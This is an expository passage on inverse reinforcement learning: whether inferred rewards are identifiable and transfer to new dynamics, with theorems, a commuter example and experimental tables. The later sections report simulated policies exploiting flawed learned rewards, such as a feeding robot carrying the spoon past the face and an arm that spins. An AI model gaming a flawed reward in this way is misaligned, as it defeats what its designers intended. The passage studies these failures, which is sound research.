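Even when two rewards have different optimal policies, optimising one may lose little under the other. For example, a planner that picks the wrong road might lose only a minute. Skalse and Abate's 2024 article shows that, in the worst case, optimal policies can be dissimilar even when the new dynamics and discount factor are close to the old ones. In the earlier misspecification paper, they had expected that the policies would "presumably" be similar, and left the analysis for later.

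To compare two rewards, the 2024 article first removes shaping and redistribution, which make no difference in the new environment. It then scales each reward to length one and takes half the straight-line distance between them. At a distance of 0, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. At the maximum of 1, they point in opposite directions, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on how much true reward an agent could lose by optimising the wrong one.

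Skalse and Abate prove that, whatever the true reward is, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour can be up to 1 apart, the maximum distance, in the new environment. This holds for any change in the dynamics, even a tiny change in a single state, and for any change in the discount factor that has an effect. Even a learner that always chose a reward from the middle of the set would be at least half the maximum distance from some true rewards.

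Their example is an agent on a grid with a slippery floor, where a move to the right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and other moves slip in the same way. One reward might give 1 for each of the three rightward landings. Another might give −1 for landing straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for landings on the left. On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, an agent maximising the first reward would go right, while one maximising the second would go left.

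That is a large change in the dynamics, but a small one has the same effect if the rewards are extreme enough. Suppose jams on the motorway go from 20% of mornings to 21%. The motorway now takes 26.3 minutes on average, which is still better than the back road under the true reward. But a reward that fits the old behaviour could value a jam at −426 and moving traffic at +74. Its average for the motorway falls from −26 at the old rate to −31 at the new one, which makes a planner switch to the back road.

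### What the worst-case theorems leave open

It is implausible that a jam is as bad as seven hours of driving, so we can reasonably limit the size of the reward. Suppose we know that each motorway outcome is worth between −60 and 0, that the motorway averages −26 with 20% jams, and that the back road is worth −30. With 21% jams, every reward that fits these facts puts the motorway between −26.4 and −25.7, so it is still the better road. With 60% jams, the range is −43 to −13, so the motorway is better under some of these rewards and worse under others. Limits on the size of the reward can therefore make transfer safe when the change is small, but they help much less when it is large.

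Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to tests that only check whether all the fitting rewards are equivalent, because these tests treat ambiguity as a failure even when the rewards differ so little that the plan would still work. They confine rewards to a fixed range and calculate how much a plan could lose under the worst reward that fits. In the commuter's case, taking the motorway loses nothing when the jam rate is 21%. At 60%, the motorway could lose up to 13 minutes and the back road up to 17. They propose choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, and collecting more data if even that loss is too large.

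Prior knowledge about what people want could also help, by letting a learner choose the reward that is far more common among those that fit the behaviour. If two people with different rewards behave identically, though, the learner receives the same data from both and returns the same answer, so it cannot be right about both, whatever rule it uses to choose among rewards. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to some set of likely rewards, and the learner always chooses from that set when it can, then any guarantee that holds within the set holds with at least 95% probability.

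They suggest simple or sparse rewards as possible sets. This would not be enough at the junction, because the true reward and the shaped one are equally sparse, each rewarding only one thing. We prefer the true one because we know people care about being at home and rarely care about turning left. That knowledge comes from outside the recorded trips, and we may not have it for less familiar preferences.

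The learner can also rule out some rewards. If it only considers rewards that depend on the state and action, S′-redistribution is impossible and the theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies. But both rewards at the junction are of this kind, and shaping averaged over the old roads was enough to make them differ. If the learner only considers rewards for a single transition, the theorem about discounting no longer applies either, but only because the discount factor then does not affect which policy is best. The person's real reward must also satisfy any such restriction, because otherwise the learner cannot find it.

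Some restrictions on the reward are more promising. The 22 features in the Pittsburgh study could not express a reward for turning left at one particular junction. They might express a reward for left turns in general, but the recorded trips would soon contradict it, because left turns in a city lead in every direction. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state would rule out a reward for pressing left, and watching the same driver after the roads had swapped would then show that she wanted to get home.

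## When an inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer

A learner can avoid mistakes like inferring a reward for pressing left by considering only rewards that depend on the state alone, or by watching the same driver under different dynamics. Under certain conditions, theorems guarantee transfer for both methods.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Potential shaping adds the average potential of the next state to the reward for an action. If two actions in the same state lead to different average potentials, they receive different additions, which a state-only reward cannot represent. The shaped reward can therefore be state-only only if, in every state, all actions lead to the same average potential. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that if only constant potentials have this property, one environment is enough to identify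 a state-only reward up to an added constant. The constant is harmless in their model because the process never ends and every plan collects it equally often. They assume that the demonstrator follows a maximum causal entropy policy and that the learner knows α, the demonstrator's degree of randomness.

The condition is easier to picture when every action has only one possible outcome. Two states count as linked if there is some state from which the person can choose to move to either one. The reward is then identifiable exactly when chains of links connect all the states. The 2017 paper on adversarial IRL stated a similar condition, but Cao and colleagues point out that it is vague about the available actions and, on some readings, not sufficient.

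Suppose someone spends every day at one of two offices and every night at one of two flats. The offices are linked because she chooses between them each morning, and the flats are linked because she chooses between them each evening, but nothing links an office to a flat. Her choices show which office and which flat she prefers. But with γ = 0.9, we could add 9 to the reward for either office and subtract 10 from the reward for either flat without changing her behaviour. If her employer then lets her work from home, we can't tell from the inferred reward whether she would like to.

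*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) also assumes a state-only reward, but concludes that watching someone in a single task can never identify it. The two results are compatible because the demonstrator in this paper never makes a mistake. A driver who always turns towards Home shows only that she prefers it to the Shop, whereas one who turns towards Home 71% of the time also shows how strongly she prefers it, provided we know how prone she is to mistakes.

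The learner can check whether any state-only reward fits the behaviour. With |S| states and |A| actions, Cao and colleagues get |A| × |S| equations in only |S| unknowns, so a solution may not exist. A state-only reward generally wouldn't fit the behaviour of a driver who hates left turns wherever they lead, unless the state also recorded how she had arrived.

### Watching the same person under different dynamics

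If the reward may depend on actions, we need a second environment to identify it. Giving Home a potential of c gave the driver a reward of 0.9c for pressing left and 1 − c for being Home, and her trips on the old roads contained no information about c. On the swapped roads, left is worth 0.9c and right is worth 0.9(1 − c), so a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 turns right with odds of exp(0.9(1 − 2c)) to 1. If she turns right on 71% of trips, c is 0 and she wants to be Home; if she turns right on 29%, c is 1 and she likes pressing left.

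The same approach works in larger worlds, where there is more to pin down. A reward over states and actions has |S| × |A| entries. A policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The |S| missing numbers are the values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values v(s) we care to choose, exactly one reward has those values and fits the behaviour:

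r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Now suppose we have watched the same person under two transition laws, P⁰ and P¹, and that she followed policies π₀ and π₁. Each environment has its own unknown values, v₀ and v₁, but both must lead to the same reward. Setting the two expressions for r(s, a) equal gives:

[v₀(s) − γ Σ P⁰(s′ | s, a) v₀(s′)] − [v₁(s) − γ Σ P¹(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)] = α log π₁(a | s) − α log π₀(a | s)

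Each state-action pair gives one such equation, and there are 2|S| unknowns. If enough of the equations are independent, they determine the reward up to a constant.

### The rank condition

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. We write the left-hand side as a matrix with a row for every state and action. The matrix E copies the value of a state to each of its actions, and P⁰ and P¹ average the values of the next states. Two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

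rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. This matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown, and its rank can be at most 2|S| − 1 because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. If the rank is lower than that, some other reward, differing by more than a constant, fits both demonstrators equally well. The test uses only the transition laws, so a learner can run it before collecting any demonstrations.

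Pairs of environments seem to pass the rank test easily unless some special feature prevents it. Rolland and colleagues generated random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, the highest possible, in all 100 trials. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, although they differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray (20% of the time in one and 40% in the other).

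Many realistic environments cannot pass this test, however. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does. Adding any reward for sunshine won't change anyone's behaviour, because nobody can make the sun shine. Rolland and colleagues prove that in this case no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward, even if the climate differs between environments.

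This matters less than it may seem, because an arbitrary reward for sunshine doesn't spoil any plan as long as the planner can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular new environment. The reward transfers if watching the demonstrator there would add no information about the reward beyond what the old environments already provide. They tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. The rank was 552, and full identification needs 799, so many rewards fitted the demonstrator's behaviour. All of them still led to the right investments in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. When they also told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), two environments were enough to identify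 it exactly.

### Demonstrators who almost fit

These results assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's exact probabilities of action. Real data only give estimates, so the most a learner can find is a reward under which the demonstrators are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a kind of transfer that allows for some error. An inferred reward r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, for every law P in the set,

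SubOpt_P(r_true, best policy for r̂ under P) ≤ ε

We plan with the inferred reward under P and score the plan by the true reward plus the entropy bonus. That score must be within ε of the best possible score, with the same ε for every law in the set.

They then show that a reward can satisfy the rank condition, fit both demonstrators almost perfectly and still transfer badly. Their example has two states, A and B, and two actions, x and y. The true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, and γ is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is A with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25 + β if the agent chooses x in state A, where β is small, and 0.25 otherwise.

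Suppose the learner gets the reward exactly backwards and infers −1 for B. In the first environment actions make no difference, so the demonstrator would choose at random under either reward. In the second, if β is 0.01, she would choose x in state A 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. An observer would need to see roughly 200,000 choices to tell these apart with any confidence. Checking the rank condition would not reveal this problem, because the rank is 3, as required, for every β above zero and drops to 2 only when β is exactly zero.

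In the new environment, x keeps the agent in A, and every other move leads to B, where it stays for good. (The article's formula puts the choice in the other state, but its figures match the version described here.) Starting in A, a planner with the reversed reward chooses x about 96% of the time, compared with about 21% for one with the true reward. Averaged over starts in A and B, the planner with the reversed reward loses about 4.81 out of a best possible score of roughly 16.2, and all of the loss comes from starts in A.

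### Angles between environments

The rank condition tests only whether two environments differ in the right way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how much the environments differ. For each environment, the changes to the reward that behaviour cannot reveal form a flat space, like a line or a plane but usually with more dimensions. Watching a demonstrator in one environment places the true reward on a copy of that environment's space. Watching a demonstrator in the other places it on a copy of the second space, so the reward must lie where the two copies cross. A small error in either copy hardly moves the crossing point if they cross at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are almost parallel.

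Principal angles extend this idea to spaces of any dimension. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the pair chosen first, and so on. For two environments, the first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the example with states A and B, θ₂ shrinks towards zero as β does.

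The main theorem concerns two demonstrators with the same reward. If both are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, each in their own environment, then that reward is ε-transferable to every possible transition law on the same states, with

ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

Here η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and the type of entropy bonus. When the angle is small, halving it makes the guarantee about four times weaker.

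Large constants weaken this guarantee. For the usual entropy bonus, the factor between ε̂ and ε grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that the agent looks ahead. In a world with two states and two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the factor is more than 10¹⁶, so to guarantee a loss below 1, the inferred reward would have to fit both demonstrators to within 10⁻¹⁶. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open when they can be improved. In practice, transfer can be much better than the bound. They inferred rewards from simulated agents on a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and tested those rewards in a south wind and in still air with the controls shifted round. Stronger winds widened the angle between the two training environments, and transfer improved, as the theorem predicts.

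A second theorem applies when there is only one demonstrator. A reward inferred under P⁰ is then ε-transferable to a new law P with

ε = (2/η) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max(P⁰, P) }

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the two laws and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. The commuter's motorway worked in the same way: once we limited the size of the reward, a small rise in the jam rate was harmless and a large one was not. Without a limit on the size of the reward, D is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

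So we want the environments we learn from to be very different from each other, unless the new environment is very close to one of them.

### Choosing which environments to observe

A learner that can choose the environment may need few demonstrations. Amin and colleagues describe a task in which a person starts in a random state and can either stay there or leave for a reference state worth zero. The learner adds a known payment for staying, which can be negative. If the person stays, the state is worth at least minus the payment, and if she leaves, it is worth at most that amount. The learner then sets a new payment so that her next choice halves the range of possible values. Each demonstration shows what she would do from every starting state, so the learner can narrow down all the values at once. If every state is worth between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each value to a range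 about 0.002 wide, however many states there are.

Usually the choice of environments is more limited. A robotics laboratory can change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, but it can't build arbitrary environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers which of a fixed set of environments to use when demonstrations are hard to collect. The proposed method first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests the next demonstration in the environment where the best policy depends most strongly on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

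The paper proves that the loss in any new environment has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the training environments. Only a different set of training environments can reduce this second part. Collecting more demonstrations, or requesting them in a cleverer order, has no effect on it.

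To test the method, the researchers created random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, which most learners could draw from ten training environments. In "uniformly diverse" sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two of the ten. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some environments were close to the others and some were isolated. The researchers then tested each learner's result in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the worst loss. The table shows this loss multiplied by 100.

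| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Taking turns first, then active choice (two-phase) | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| An earlier method of designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Robust imitation across environments, no planning | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
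| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the uniformly diverse sets, having several environments mattered far more than choosing carefully among them. Even robust imitation, which deploys one fixed policy everywhere, got most of the benefit. Careful choice mattered more in the arbitrarily diverse sets, where cycling through the environments wastes demonstrations on ones that reveal little. The theory requires an initial period of cycling, but leaving it out gave slightly better results in both kinds of set.

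The angles between pairs of environments were a poor guide to which set would work better. The second principal angle averaged 0.03 radians in the uniformly diverse sets and 0.57 in the arbitrarily diverse ones, yet the uniformly diverse sets gave much lower losses. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem covers two demonstrators, and they warn that extending it to more by taking the best pair may give loose bounds. A set of ten environments can presumably cover more than any two of them do.

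An environment can also be informative when the demonstrator cannot succeed in it. In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes and often picked ones where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator moved at random, which showed that she had no preference among the squares she could reach. The learner did as well after 20 demonstrations when it actively chose mazes from the start as after 100 when it took them in turn.

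### Why one environment did worse than cloning

With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL did worse than behaviour cloning in both types of set. This counts against the argument that an objective carries over better than copied behaviour. The paper attributes IRL's poor result to the part of the loss that data cannot reduce, but it doesn't explain why cloning, which also saw only one environment, did better. The explanation below is an inference from how the two methods work.

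A clone acts like a planner whose reward is α log π, which is one of many rewards that fit the demonstrations, and IRL finds a different one. In this experiment the algorithm started from a reward of zero and never moved it in directions that leave the behaviour unchanged, so it ended close to the smallest reward that fits. Nothing in the data favours that reward over the others that fit. At the junction, the fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares has c at about 0.55, which is just enough to send a planner that makes no mistakes the wrong way after the roads swap.

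The planner also relies on its choice more heavily than the clone does. It compares distant states and steers towards the ones that score well. Behaviour in one environment doesn't settle these comparisons, so the planner steers partly by values that the algorithm filled in arbitrarily. The clone only repeats habits, which may be out of date, so it won't cross the map to reach a state that scores well only because of those values.

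The tasks probably helped the clone too. The researchers drew the true reward at random for every combination of state and action, so an action that was good in itself stayed good wherever it led. In the commuter example, a road's value depended only on where it went, and the clone drove into the barrier when the bridge closed. So cloning probably wouldn't win in general.

### Estimating the reward and the plan together

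Even when the reward is identifiable, the learner has to estimate it from limited data and plan with the estimate. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) compares the obvious procedure, estimating the reward before planning, with solving both steps at once.

The data consist of demonstrations in a source environment and recorded transitions from a target environment without demonstrations. The demonstrations give equations for the reward, and the target transitions give equations for the value of each action. If the learner solves the reward equations imperfectly and then freezes the reward, the leftover error passes directly into the target values. In the coupled method, the source estimate can still adjust while the learner solves the target equations. The paper proves that this cancels the main effect of the leftover error. Errors from estimating the source dynamics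 and from limited target data remain.

The researchers tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. They changed the dynamics, the discount factor and the degree of randomness between source and target. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, the results at three settings of the target's randomness were:

| | Low randomness | Medium | High |
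|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in state values, separate steps | 83.38 | 72.77 | 22.60 |
| Squared error in state values, coupled | 6.74 | 6.33 | 2.87 |
| Loss from the resulting policy, separate steps | 0.171 | 0.0595 | 0.0554 |
| Loss from the resulting policy, coupled | 0.168 | 0.0570 | 0.0546 |

Coupling made the value estimates far more accurate but the treatment decisions only slightly better. An error that raises the value of every treatment in a state by the same amount makes the estimates wrong but doesn't change which treatment looks best, so a large fall in error can leave most decisions unchanged. The better estimates are still useful for predicting how well a policy will do before using it.

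Coupling cannot distinguish between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. Someone still has to supply an anchor, in this case the reward for giving no treatment in each of the 128 states. That is as many values as one environment leaves undetermined. If these values are wrong, the learner will converge on the wrong reward, and the coupled method will do so with less data.

### What the guarantees require of people

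The demonstrators in these experiments were all simulated agents that fitted the assumed model. A person would fit it only if several conditions held.

The person's reward has to be the same in every environment. Kasparov's wish to win was not the same in a public match as at home with his daughter. Amin and colleagues allow for some variation by splitting the reward into a part that the person brings to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a part specific to the task, such as getting the car parked. The learner has to know the task-specific part, and the total reward has to be the sum of the two. Most real datasets also pool different people, which makes a shared reward even less plausible. The assumption can be partly checked when there are more than two actions. There are then more equations than unknowns, so often no single reward will fit two people whose rewards differ.

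The theorems also assume that her degree of randomness is known. If it is unknown but constant, dividing the equations by α leaves the same equations for r/α, so the learner gets the right reward on the wrong scale, and the scale doesn't affect which plan is best. Randomness that changes with the environment is a more serious problem, because people make most of their mistakes in new environments and the method treats those mistakes as evidence about what they want.

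Suppose the driver at the junction wants to get Home but, in the first weeks after the swap, often presses left out of habit. If she turns right on only 40% of trips, the formula puts c at about 0.73. The learner then infers a reward of 0.65 for pressing left and only 0.27 for being Home, although she would say that she kept forgetting about the roads. To avoid this error, we would have to wait until she had adapted, and know when she had. Rolland and colleagues accept that people do not follow their idealised model. They extend their results from entropy to a wider family of bonuses, but leave open whether any of these describes real behaviour better.

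*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the guarantee still holds if the demonstrator behaves as though she had a reward close to her true one, but with an extra loss proportional to her own shortfall. More demonstrations don't remove that loss. The result also requires her to follow the same slightly wrong reward in every environment. A driver with a habit of pressing left doesn't meet this condition.

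Somebody also has to vary the environment, which is easy in a driving simulator but impractical in a real city. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person while her surroundings change by themselves, as markets do. For a commuter, roadworks and bridge closures would serve the same purpose. The learner then cannot choose what it observes. Amin and colleagues analyse an agent that faces whatever tasks come along, proposes a plan for each, and receives a demonstration whenever a person finds the plan noticeably worse than her own. They prove an upper limit on the number of these mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. With 22 unknown weights, as in the Pittsburgh study, and a tolerance of 0.01 on their normalised scale, the limit is about 7,600. An agent that reached it would make no more mistakes, but nobody can predict when the mistakes will come or how bad each one will be.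 The method also relies on the person noticing each mistake, and she might miss one in a complicated plan.

Finally, the worlds in these studies are small, and the learner typically knows which features matter and how each action changes the state. The largest world described here has 400 states. Google's road graph has 200 million, so the matrix in the rank condition would have 400 million columns. Each theorem also assumes that the environments share the same states and differ only in how actions lead from one state to another. Observing the commuter on two sets of roads can show how much they want to be Home, but if the town opens a ferry, the theorems don't cover being on board, because neither set of roads includes that state.

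## Experiments that optimise a learned reward in a new setting

The theorems about transfer treat the reward as a table with one entry for each state, or for each action in each state. No table could cover a walking robot's continuous range of joint angles and speeds, so researchers train a neural network to calculate the reward instead. The network outputs a number for every state, including states that no demonstrator visited. Its outputs for those states depend on how it happens to generalise, so they can be wrong even when the reward would count as identified under the theorems.

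### Separating the reward from the shaping

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine designed adversarial IRL to learn rewards that survive a change of dynamics. As they describe it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the method trains a policy against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator looks at a single step, from state s by action a to state s′, and estimates the probability that the demonstrator took it and not the policy:

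D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / [exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)]

Training alternates between the discriminator, which learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's, and the policy, which learns to maximise log D − log(1 − D). This objective equals f − log π, and maximising it makes the policy harder to tell apart from the demonstrator. Once the policy behaves identically to the demonstrator, the discriminator's best output is one half everywhere, which requires f = log π.

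If f can be any function of the state and action, the method therefore ends up with log π, the reward that keeps a planner at the barrier on the closed bridge. To prevent this, Fu, Luo and Levine split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and h is a shaping potential. After training, the learner discards h and uses only g in the new environment.

The junction with the swapped roads shows how the split works. Suppose that on the old roads the driver turns left, towards Home, on 71% of trips. To match this, f has to be 0.9 higher for turning left than for turning right. Both turns start from the same state, so g(s) and h(s) are the same for both, and the difference must come from γh(s′). With γ = 0.9, h must be 1 higher at Home than at the Shop. Once she has arrived, she has nothing left to choose, so f must be log 1 = 0 in both places. This means g must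 also be 1 higher at Home, so the learner has recovered her wish to be there. If g could depend on the action, it could have rewarded turning left instead.

In general, g equals the true reward plus a constant if each action has only one possible outcome, the true reward depends only on the state, and chains of the links Cao and colleagues describe connect all the states.

Fu, Luo and Levine first checked this in random worlds with 16 states, where the state-only version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward could depend on actions did only slightly better than random behaviour when the dynamics changed. They then turned to two larger simulations. In one, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrator went round a wall on the left, and the researchers then moved the wall so that the only way round was on the right. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant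 runs forwards, and the researchers disabled and shrank two of its front legs. In both cases they trained a new policy on the frozen reward and scored it by the true one. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these average scores over five runs:

| What the agent used | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
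| Adversarial IRL, reward for states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied in the original environment | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Earlier adversarial method, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. The reward for states and actions led the agent back to the path that the wall now blocked, and did no better than copying. (The earlier method did badly even on most of the original tasks, so its scores tell us little about transfer.)

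Restricting the reward to states lowered scores in the original environments, from 1,840 to 892 on a running task called HalfCheetah. A developer who chose between the two rewards by their training results would therefore have picked the one that failed to transfer in the maze and ant tests.

The ant with the state-only reward learned to crawl on its hind legs but reached only 41% of the score possible with the true reward. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) attribute this shortfall to the fact that a state-only reward cannot penalise large forces, as the true reward in such tasks does. For the same reason, their own ant with a state-only reward moved violently and sometimes flipped over. Their method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on actions again. To keep shaping out of the reward, they replace the freely fitted h with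 an estimate of empowerment, a measure of how much the agent can influence which state comes next.

In the EAIRL versions of the two tests, the disabled ant scored 348 with EAIRL, 176 with the state-only reward and 433 with the true reward. The maze scores, in the same order, were −7.0, −8.1 and −5.0. EAIRL clearly improves on the state-only reward, but the improvement probably depends on the task. Fixing the shaping term to empowerment selects, from all the rewards that fit the behaviour, the one under which each state is worth as much as the control it gives. That may be roughly true of running and steering, but it would be false of someone who values sleep, which gives them little control.

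### Training a new agent on an old reward

An easier test keeps the same environment and replaces only the agent. The researchers freeze the learned reward, use it to train a new policy that starts from random behaviour, and score that policy by the true reward. If the learned reward describes the task, the new policy should score well.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that many rewards do not. They studied rewards learned from comparisons instead of demonstrations. An agent tries things out, a judge looks at pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one, and a network learns a reward from the choices. The agent then trains on this reward, produces new clips, and the process repeats. The standard assumption about the judge is the Bradley–Terry model:

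P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

where r(A) is the total reward in clip A. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. In these experiments the judge was a program that followed the formula exactly, using the true reward, so nothing that went wrong was due to human psychology.

McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained on HalfCheetah, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. At each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. The longer the original agent had trained, the better it performed and the worse the new agents did. An agent that trains for longer between rounds produces mostly good clips, so the judge rarely compares bad behaviour with mediocre behaviour. They suspect that the network then learns to make fine distinctions among good runs, and that its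 reward is a poor guide for a new agent, which behaves badly at first. They didn't find the same pattern in small worlds with discrete states.

A learned reward can also be wrong in places the original agent rarely visits. In a world with two rooms, the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room, so it rarely leaves and the data contain little information about the outer one. The network sometimes gives a square in the outer room a high reward by accident. The original agent never finds that square, but a new agent trained to maximise the learned reward may go there and stay. With a single network, some new agents did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the networks rarely overrated the same square. Averaging made almost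 no difference to the original agent, so the problem could not be detected from its performance.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward works only for the agent trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy and used the reward as a training aid. Researchers disagree about how far this criticism applies to rewards inferred from demonstrations. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, hold that adversarial methods tie the reward to particular expert trajectories, so it cannot be used to train new policies from scratch. But the maze and ant scores came from newly trained policies, and McKinney and colleagues cite another method that infers rewards from demonstrations and whose rewards trained new agents to match the expert.

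In later tests, the weakness appeared in some tasks but not others. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct flawed rewards, then trained new agents on them. The corrected rewards mostly remained effective. Longer training improved the outcome in a simulation of pandemic control, but in a simulation of glucose monitoring, the policy got worse when it trained for far more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. The paper recommends giving a new agent the same amount of training as before. This is sensible for repeating a task, but it rules out using the reward with a stronger optimiser, which is much of the purpose of value learning.

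### Rewards that pick up the wrong feature

A network can also learn to reward something that merely accompanied success. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reliance on spurious correlations "reward confusion".

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tried to produce reward misidentification under favourable conditions. Their three simulated tasks were moving a jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a reward network on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 new ones. They then trained some policies on the learned reward and others on the true reward.

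| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparisons judged correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success, policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Success, policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Learned reward's score for its own policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |

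The last two rows show that the learned reward ranks the bad policy above the good one in every task. The poor results therefore can't be explained by the agent failing to find good behaviour, and a more thorough search would have done equally badly.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from in front, so a spoon's distance from the mouth almost always matched its signed position (how far in front of the mouth it was). The network learned to reward a low signed position. A spoon ten centimetres behind the mouth has a position of minus ten, which earned more reward than a position of zero. The robot therefore carried the food past the patient's face towards the back of the head. In the reaching task, good runs happened to be very slightly faster than bad ones, so the network learned a small reward for speed. An arm can earn much more of this reward by spinning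 far faster than any arm in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun.

Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, which helped a great deal in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the spoon's position does matter but the network had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. Adding noise to the judge's choices made the policies much worse, and so did letting the judge skip pairs in which both runs were bad. In both cases, the networks' accuracy on new comparisons was at least as high as with a perfect judge. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than networks trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

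Success also depends on what the reward network can observe. When it could not see the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but let the food fall off, and success dropped from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it could not see the food either. The scratching task failed even with more data, larger networks, perfect judgements and all the relevant measurements. It improved sharply only when the researchers supplied the concept the reward was about, by adding an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

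A flawed reward can also pass a transfer test by luck, so one successful transfer is weak evidence that the reward is right. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world in which a network learned the reward for reaching a goal from an expert's moves, but relied on incidental cues. When the researchers added a second goal block, the network's outputs were distorted, yet an agent trained on them still did well by the true reward. The same learned reward would have sent an agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of zero.

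### Why low error does not prevent bad plans

A learned reward can be correct on 97% of comparisons and still produce an arm that spins, because the test measures errors only on recorded behaviour, while the optimiser selects whatever behaviour has the highest reward, whether or not it was recorded.

Suppose the commuter cares only about time, and a network learns from recorded trips how long each route takes. It predicts the correct average times for the motorway (26 minutes) and the back road (30 minutes). One trip in 1,000 used a quarry track and took 90 minutes, but the network predicts 10 minutes for that track. Its average error is 80/1,000 = 0.08 minutes, or about five seconds per trip, and it picks the faster trip in about 99.8% of random pairs. A planner that minimises predicted time would take the quarry track every morning, which is 64 minutes slower than the motorway.

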